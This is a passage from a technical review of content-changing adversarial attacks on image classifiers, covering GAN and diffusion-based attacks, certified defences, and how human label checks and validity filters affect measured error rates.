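The attack loss is the classifier's score for the requested label minus its highest score for any other label, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. The function s(l) equals 2 + l for positive l and 1 + eˡ otherwise. Lowering the attack loss from 2 to 0 reduces s from 4 to 2, but lowering it from −3 to −5 only reduces s from 1.05 to 1.01. The generator therefore gains little from making a mistake more extreme. At randomly chosen steps, training uses only the realism loss.

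People agreed with the requested label on 80% of the images that fooled Wong and Kolter's certified network, compared with 90% for an ordinary network. The certified network is harder to attack in the limited sense that more of the images that fool it don't look like the requested digit.

For comparison, Dunn and colleagues collected the images that the certified network misclassified when the generator had not been retrained. These are the errors that a plain test on unperturbed generated images would find. People agreed with only 66% of the labels, so about a third of these errors were false alarms.

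They also trained a classifier against the attack. In each round they retrained the generator, added 80,000 of its images to the training set, and continued training the classifier until it got nearly all of them right. After 30 rounds, retraining the generator could still make over 80% of its images fool the classifier. The same kind of training soon stopped Song and colleagues' search, because their generator was fixed and a classifier can learn the limited range of errors it produces. A retrained generator can produce new ones. Retraining also has a drawback for someone testing a classifier for ordinary use, because the new images may be of digits that hardly anybody writes.

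The method also worked on photographs. Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN for 40 steps, after which its images fooled an ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time. When they targeted particular wrong labels, a standard measure of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12.

### Coarse and fine changes

Generators build images in stages, and an attack can interfere at any of them. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses StyleGAN, which has separate inputs for style and noise. The style inputs control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour. The noise inputs add random patterns at each layer of the generator, rather than to the finished pixels, and affect only small details. At each step, the attack moves every style or noise value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's probability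 for its least likely label. It stops once the classifier is wrong.

They tested a smoothed ResNet-50, built with Cohen and colleagues' method and σ = 0.5, on 400 images of each kind. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% after noise changes and 21.7% after style changes. They don't say which network the search targeted. If it had targeted the smoothed one, accuracy should have been close to zero, as it was for their undefended classifiers. The images were therefore probably made for another network, and attacking the smoothed one directly would lower its accuracy further. The smoothing guarantee doesn't cover these changes, so the result doesn't contradict it.

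Their tests on LSUN, a dataset of scenes and objects, show how little protection carries over from pixel perturbations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under the StyleGAN attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | – | 0.0% |
| On PGD-perturbed images | 81.2% | 56.7% | 6.3% |
| On StyleGAN attack images | 89.5% | 39.4% | 78.4% |

Training on images with changed content raised clean accuracy slightly and gave some protection against PGD. Xiao and colleagues found hardly any protection against PGD on CIFAR-10, so the protection may depend on the generator. StyleGAN's noise inputs allow much finer changes than a latent vector does.

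In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), Dunn, Hanu and colleagues measured how large a change each classifier can withstand. They perturbed BigGAN's activations as it generated an image, scaling each perturbation by how much that activation normally varies. BigGAN's early layers control shape and position, and its late layers control edges and texture. The search started with a small limit on the total perturbation and relaxed it until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the average size of perturbation needed, so higher figures mean a more robust classifier. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

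| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet50, trained against l2 changes | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet50, trained against l-infinity changes | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

Training against pixel perturbations made ResNet50 at least 14 times as resistant to changes in the last six layers, but reduced its resistance to changes in the first six to about a third of its previous level. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mostly on fine texture. A network that learns to ignore texture has to depend more on coarse features, including some that are only loosely related to the correct label.

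Lower accuracy is another possible explanation. The two robust networks classify 57.9% and 55.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% for ResNet50 and 85.2% for EfficientNet-B4. The four classifiers rank in the same order in the first column as they do in accuracy. This fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that classifiers that resist realistic changes better also tend to be more accurate on new data, though four classifiers are too few to separate the two explanations. On MNIST, where robust training reduces accuracy only slightly, it had no effect on resistance to coarse changes.

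When the search could use every layer, the robust networks withstood far larger changes than the ordinary ResNet50 and did about as well as EfficientNet-B4. Pixel robustness is therefore a disadvantage only against attacks limited to coarse changes.

### Tests with diffusion models

Most of the recent attacks use diffusion models, which build an image over many steps and let the attacker steer each one. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generates an image from a text prompt while steering it so that an ordinary ResNet-50 gives it a wrong label. The steering stops when the classifier makes the mistake and resumes if later steps undo it. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time against this classifier. Defended classifiers were then tested on these images and on the output of three earlier diffusion attacks. Across the four attacks, success rates ranged from 35% to 53% on an adversarially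 trained ResNet-50 and from 39% to 56% on a smoothed classifier.

Much of this may have little to do with the attacks. The ordinary ResNet-50 got 28% of the generated images wrong before any attack, even though Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues had already discarded ambiguous labels such as "drake". One earlier attack, SD-NAE, had success rates between 51% and 62% on four undefended classifiers and both of these defended ones. We would expect such similar rates on such different classifiers if many of the images no longer showed the requested object, but not if the errors were real. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged nearly half of that attack's images invalid. They consider only the success rates on the classifier under attack reliable.

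Steering a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient can add noise to an image without changing its content much. *NatADiff* (Collins, French et al., 2025) compared images generated with and without the gradient and found that they differed by little more than a small pixel perturbation. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, while the gradient moves it toward the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, which for most classifiers differs only by a faint pattern.

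To prevent this, Collins and colleagues average the classifier's output over transformed copies of the image, which weakens such patterns. They also steer the image towards a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one. Images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 then fooled the following classifiers.

| Classifier | PGD on existing photographs | NatADiff |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5.2% | 72.1% |
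| Inception-v3 | 11.8% | 68.3% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 4.9% | 65.3% |
| Inception, adversarially trained | 8.1% | 66.8% |

Adversarial training made little difference, but the rates are probably too high for all four classifiers because an image that deliberately mixes a burger with a banana may not have one correct label. Images made with the gradient push alone and a random wrong label fooled each of the eight classifiers that the attack hadn't targeted between 26% and 35% of the time. That is close to the 28% error on unattacked images in the VENOM test, which used the same family of diffusion models.

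Two attacks from autumn 2026 avoid part of the labelling problem by editing 1,000 existing photographs. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) convert a photograph into the diffusion model's latent form and alter it there, without needing access to the classifier's gradient. One version estimates the gradient by shifting the latent numbers slightly in random directions and measuring how the classifier's probabilities change. With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced average accuracy on eleven ordinary classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best earlier attack that relied on a substitute classifier. Its strongest versions also outperformed earlier attacks of that kind on four adversarially trained networks.

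In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) search for plain-language editing instructions that cause classifier errors. A language model proposes changes to the background, weather or surface colour, an image editor carries them out, and the classifier's scores guide the next proposals. The language model also checks that the main object is still there. The method succeeded more often than four earlier attacks on all eight classifiers they tested, including two that were adversarially trained. An instruction that works on one photograph often works on others of the same class, so the method can describe a classifier's faults as well as find individual errors.

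Varying content requires a generative model, but both attacks show that a tester can start from held-out images instead of newly generated ones. People have already checked the labels of the held-out images, although the edit can still change what an image shows.

### Certificates for changes of content

These recent studies provide no evidence that networks trained against pixel perturbations are much safer from changes of content. They provide less evidence about current certified networks, because the only certified defence they attack is randomized smoothing. None of them attacks a Lipschitz network such as LipNeXt. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a new kind of certified classifier, but covers only l2 changes and lists attacks on image content as an open problem.

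Applying randomized smoothing to the latent vector z can certify a network against changes of content. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the smoothed classifier generates many images from noisy copies of z and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives a radius around z within which no perturbation can change this label, however many pixels change.

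The certified radius covers little of the variety a generator offers. At σ = 0.10, one of the noise levels in the study, the radius would be about 0.38 even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label. Two random latent vectors of BigGAN, one of the generators in the study, are typically about 16 apart. The certificate therefore covers slight variations on one image but not most other images of the same object.

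It also applies only to images from that generator, and an ordinary photograph does not come with a latent vector. It does not establish that the label is correct, either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues test only images on which their two classifiers agree and treat the shared answer as correct, so a mistake that both classifiers make would count as a robust prediction.

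## Human checks of whether generated images carry the right label

When a tester requests an image of a 7 and the classifier labels it a 1, the classifier may have misclassified a 7 or the generator may have drawn a 1. A person has to look at the image to find out which, and these checks can change the measured error rate considerably.

### Why accurate classifiers are affected most

Suppose a share g of generated images don't show what the tester requested, and the classifier gets a share e of the others wrong. If it reads most of the misdrawn images correctly, false alarms make up roughly

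g / (g + e)

of all apparent errors. As in the earlier example, the table assumes that the generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of requests.

| Classifier's real error rate | Apparent errors in 10,000 images | Share that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,100 | 9% |
| 1% | about 200 | 50% |
| 0.13% (the best on MNIST) | about 113 | 88% |

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes DeepJanus, a tool that turns an MNIST digit into a line drawing and bends the lines until the classifier's output changes. The tool searched for errors in two versions of the same network, one with 99.11% test accuracy and one with 84.34%. People then looked at 90 altered digits from each search. They still saw the original digit in 82 of the images misclassified by the less accurate network, but in only 69 of those misclassified by the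 more accurate one. They were also less sure about those 69, with an average confidence of 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the 82.

DeepJanus starts from digits that the network classifies correctly, so the formula above doesn't apply to it. The more likely explanation is that a digit must be bent further before an accurate network misclassifies it, and a digit bent further is more likely to have become a different one. Only one person judged each image, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

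### How people label the images

Song and colleagues checked labels by a majority vote of five workers, which matched the official labels of 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. They tested their attack on digits and faces because small photographs and pictures of clothes are harder to label.

Majority voting is more reliable on clear images. If each of five workers is right 92% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right 99.5% of the time. On an odd digit that each worker gets right only 60% of the time, the majority will be right 68% of the time. The 99.6% result therefore shows that the procedure works on ordinary digits, but the procedure may be less reliable on the strange digits that an attack produces.

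In their 2019 work on retraining a generator, Dunn and colleagues took more precautions against careless answers. They hid images with known labels among the others and set a minimum time for each question. They also instructed workers to give particular answers to certain questions, and about 10% of the submitted work failed this check.

Studies in software testing have mostly used two assessors per image and dropped the images on which the assessors disagreed. This takes fewer judgments than collecting five votes per image, but it removes the ambiguous images, whose labels are the most likely to be doubtful.

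The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Merabishvili and colleagues told their two assessors which class each image was supposed to show and asked whether it was a valid example. Someone asked this way might accept a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 as either digit. Asking people to choose from all ten digits avoids suggesting an answer.

### Realism is a separate question

For both certified networks, Song and colleagues tested whether people could spot the artificial image when it was paired with an ordinary MNIST digit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

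| Certified network under attack | Large pixel changes | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Assuming that people recognised some artificial images with certainty and guessed the rest, they recognised 86% and 75% of the pixel-altered images, and 54% and 56% of the generated ones. The generated images therefore looked more natural, but people still recognised more than half of them.

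Dunn and colleagues gave workers a harder task: finding one generated digit among nine real ones. If the generated digits had been perfectly realistic, workers would have picked the wrong image 90% of the time. They picked the wrong one 53% of the time with the original generator, and 50% after Dunn and colleagues retrained it to fool Wong and Kolter's network. Retraining therefore hardly affected realism, and most of the visible flaws must have come from the original generator.

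The correctness of the labels changed much more. People confirmed the intended label for 66% of apparent errors before retraining and 80% after. One explanation, based on the formula for false alarms, is that retraining produces many more real mistakes and so lowers the share of misdrawn digits. A realism score would barely have shown this difference, so it can't replace a label check. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* sensibly reports label preservation, realism and ambiguity separately.

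### Correcting an error count

The 66% figure allows an estimate of how much wrong labels could affect a certified network's score. Suppose a network has the same error rates on held-out digits as Wong and Kolter's. Suppose also that its predictions differ from the intended labels on 300 of 10,000 generated digits, and that PGD finds errors near another 300. If people confirm 66% of the first 300, 198 are real errors and 102 are not.

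| | Held-out digits | Generated, before correction | Generated, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 1.80% | 3.00% | 1.98% |
| Attacked error | 4.11% | 6.00% | 4.98% to 6.00% |

Before the correction, clean error appears to be 1.2 percentage points higher on the generated digits than on the held-out ones. After the correction, the difference is 0.18 points, well within the margin of error of about 0.4. A tester who skipped the human check would have reported a weakness that may not exist.

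The attacked error has a range because PGD might have made the network misclassify some of the 102 images anyway. If the network's answer to one of these images is correct and certified, no perturbation within the limit can change it, so the tester can remove the image from the attacked count as well. If all 102 have certificates, the attacked error is 4.98%, which is 0.87 points above the held-out rate. This difference is larger than the margin of about 0.6, so some of the extra error under attack is real in this example.

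The 198 is a lower estimate because the network can also be wrong on images whose intended label is wrong. For example, the tester may request a 7, people see a 1, and the network outputs 2. If people see no digit at all, the image should be removed from the test. The tester therefore needs to record which label people chose, as well as whether it matched the intended one.

With five workers per image, checking only the 300 apparent errors would take 1,500 judgements, and checking all 10,000 images would take 50,000. The smaller check would miss images where the network repeated the generator's mistake, but a small random sample of the other 9,700 would show how common those are. The 66% comes from roughly 1,000 judgements about one generator and one network, so another tester would have to measure this share again.

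### How often test generators keep the label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five tools that produce test images for classifiers. They call an image valid if people can confidently give it one of the permitted labels, and they measured separately whether it had kept its original label. Each tool produced 100 images that fooled an MNIST classifier and 100 that fooled an SVHN house-number classifier, always starting from the digit 5. Altogether, 220 people assessed the images, with two people assessing each image.

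| Tool | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, with patches or brightness | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, with faint noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | A generator's latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside a generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
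| DeepJanus | The lines of a drawing | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The "label kept" columns give the share of valid images that kept their label. On MNIST, the two tools that use a generator nearly always produced a recognisable digit, but over 40% of those digits were no longer 5s, so the classifier may well have been right about them.

The SVHN results are harder to explain, because faint noise shouldn't turn half of all house numbers into different ones. SVHN photographs are small and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, and the two assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter of the altered images. Showing people unaltered SVHN images too would reveal how much of the loss comes from the tools.

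Riccio and Tonella also tested four of the tools on ImageNet, using 20 pictures of pizza for each. All 20 images from Feature Perturbations kept their label, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as low as about 83%.

They also propose almost exactly the method under discussion. Developers could draw new images with a generator, filter them for validity, and then fool the classifier with imperceptible pixel changes. This order helps with labelling because people can check the generated images before the attack, when nobody has yet selected them for disagreeing with the classifier. The DLFuzz result suggests that faint noise added afterwards rarely changes which digit an MNIST image shows.

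### Comparing generative models

Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. For up to 250 rounds, the search takes a set of 25 latent vectors, changes them at random, and keeps the ten that bring the classifier closest to a mistake. They began with 100 latent vectors for each task and generator, and recruited 364 people to assess the resulting images. The table shows for how many apparent errors people confirmed the intended label when the search used the larger of two starting step sizes.

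| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

In 11 of the 15 cases, people confirmed fewer than half of the apparent errors. The diffusion model preserved labels much better than the GAN on photographs but much worse on digits. Maryam and colleagues say that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their figures, 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, differ by a factor of only about seven.

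Some of the published percentages come from very few images. For example, the VAE's 100% label preservation on MNIST with the smaller step size is based on two images. Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that larger steps damage the labels in general. For the diffusion model on SVHN, however, human checkers confirmed the labels of 15 of 66 images made with small steps and 4 of 95 made with large ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

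Maryam and colleagues' validity rates aren't directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because the two studies treat disagreements between assessors differently. In Riccio and Tonella's study, for example, assessors agreed about 74 of the 100 house-number images that Sinvad generated, and judged 67 valid. Riccio and Tonella divide 67 by 74 and report 90%, whereas Maryam and colleagues' method would divide by 100 and give 67%.

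These searches move the latent vector towards the point where the classifier changes its answer, which is often close to where the picture actually becomes something else. Adding a little pixel noise while keeping the latent vector fixed doesn't change the content in this way. The low rates in the table are therefore a reason for caution about searching the latent space, but they probably overstate the labelling problem for generated images perturbed with pixel noise.

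### The truncation study

Merabishvili and colleagues examined whether truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards the average, makes test images more reliable. They used StyleGAN2 generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main search blends an image towards a rival class until the classifier's prediction changes. A simpler search, called first-flip, only increases the truncation until the prediction changes. For each setting, people checked 25 images that had changed the prediction.

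| Dataset | Setting | Latent vectors tried | Confirmed, out of 25 | Confirmed per 100 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No truncation | 504 | 11 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 4.4 |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | First-flip | 499 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No truncation | 431 | 23 | 5.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adaptive | 169 | 22 | 13.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | First-flip | 93 | 25 | 26.9 |
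| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 275 | 13 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | First-flip | 266 | 16 | 6.0 |

Merabishvili and colleagues call the last column the fault detection rate and define it as the share of validated images that cause a mistake. But their figures match the number of confirmed images divided by the number of latent vectors tried, apart from small rounding differences. The column therefore measures how efficiently the search finds confirmed errors, so a classifier with a high figure needn't have a high error rate.

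With truncation at 0.6, people confirmed the labels of 20 out of 25 MNIST images, up from 11 without truncation. The difference is 36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25, so truncation probably helped, although 0.6 was the best of several settings and some of its lead may be luck. People confirmed 17 images at 0.5, and chance could easily explain the gap between 17 and 20, so the study can't distinguish between neighbouring settings. On CIFAR-10, truncation at 0.5 raised the confirmed share only from 52% to 64%, so most of the gain came from finding the 25 images in fewer attempts.

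### Automatic validity filters

Checking images by hand takes time, so testers often use software to discard the bad ones. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists measures such as the similarity between a new image and the one it came from, but also describes manual inspection as common.

Riccio and Tonella tested two filters, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the classifier's own training images. A VAE rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the filters reject an image if its rebuilt copy is too poor. SelfOracle sets its cut-off so that only a small share of ordinary images would be rejected, and Riccio and Tonella used 0.01%. DAIV also needs a set of irrelevant images, such as clothes when the task is to read digits, and sets the cut-off that best separates these from ordinary images.

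They found that the filters agreed with people 78% of the time on average and consider this a good match. But people judged most of the images valid, so a rule that accepts every image would also agree with them most of the time. The last row of the table gives that rule's agreement rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Filter | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
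| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

Neither filter did better than accepting everything. SelfOracle rejected 29 of the 95 images that people rejected. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle also rejected all 46 of that tool's valid house numbers. It did even worse on DeepXplore's MNIST images, accepting all 18 that people had rejected and rejecting 60 of the 75 that people had accepted. These digits had marks in the background, which is always black in MNIST. People ignored the marks, but the VAE was trained on images without them.

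A filter such as SelfOracle measures how closely an image resembles the training data. It may therefore discard a 7 in unfamiliar handwriting, which a tester would especially want to keep. It also doesn't check whether an image matches its label, and SelfOracle accepted all the house numbers Sinvad generated, although few of them still showed the 5 they were labelled as.

### When the tested classifier does the filtering

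Some testers, including Merabishvili and colleagues, use the classifier under test as a filter, which makes its error rate look too low. Maryam and colleagues also drop any image that the classifier misclassifies at the start. With the diffusion model, this removed 13 of the 100 starting MNIST digits. Some of the 13 may have been misdrawn and others real classifier errors, but the filter removes both.

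The effect on the attacked error can be large. In the invented test from earlier, removing the clean errors left 1,070 errors on 9,820 generated images, or 10.9%. Suppose the tester also keeps only the images that the classifier labels confidently, and this removes another 1,000 images, 700 of which the attack would have turned into errors. The attacked error falls to 370 out of 8,820, or 4.2%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

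Filtering out images that the tested classifier is unsure about makes comparisons between classifiers unfair, because a classifier that is unsure about more of the difficult images is tested on an easier set. Using the same images for every classifier would prevent this. The tester could select them with a separate model, but would then lose any image that both this model and the tested classifier misclassify.

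The adaptive setting in the truncation study has a related problem. If the classifier doesn't give an image its intended label, the method redraws the image with more truncation until it does. When the image is an unusual 7 that the classifier misreads, the method has already found a real error, but it discards that error by making the 7 more typical and then searches for a different one nearby.

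### Unrealistic but recognisable images

Dunn and colleagues argue in their 2021 study that test images don't have to be realistic. If a classifier recognises a palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear, it is relying on the wrong feature, even if the palace looks artificial. In earlier work, they also counted any recognisable image as a fair test, whereas Song and colleagues wanted images that look real. Riccio and Tonella likewise distinguish validity from realism, giving the example of a digitally altered dog that looks unnatural but is obviously still an animal.

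This argument is good when the purpose is to find faults, but weaker when it is to estimate how often a classifier will fail in ordinary use, since images that never occur don't affect that rate. In either case, people have to agree on what the image shows. If the change that added clouds also added towers and battlements, the classifier may have been right to call the palace a castle.
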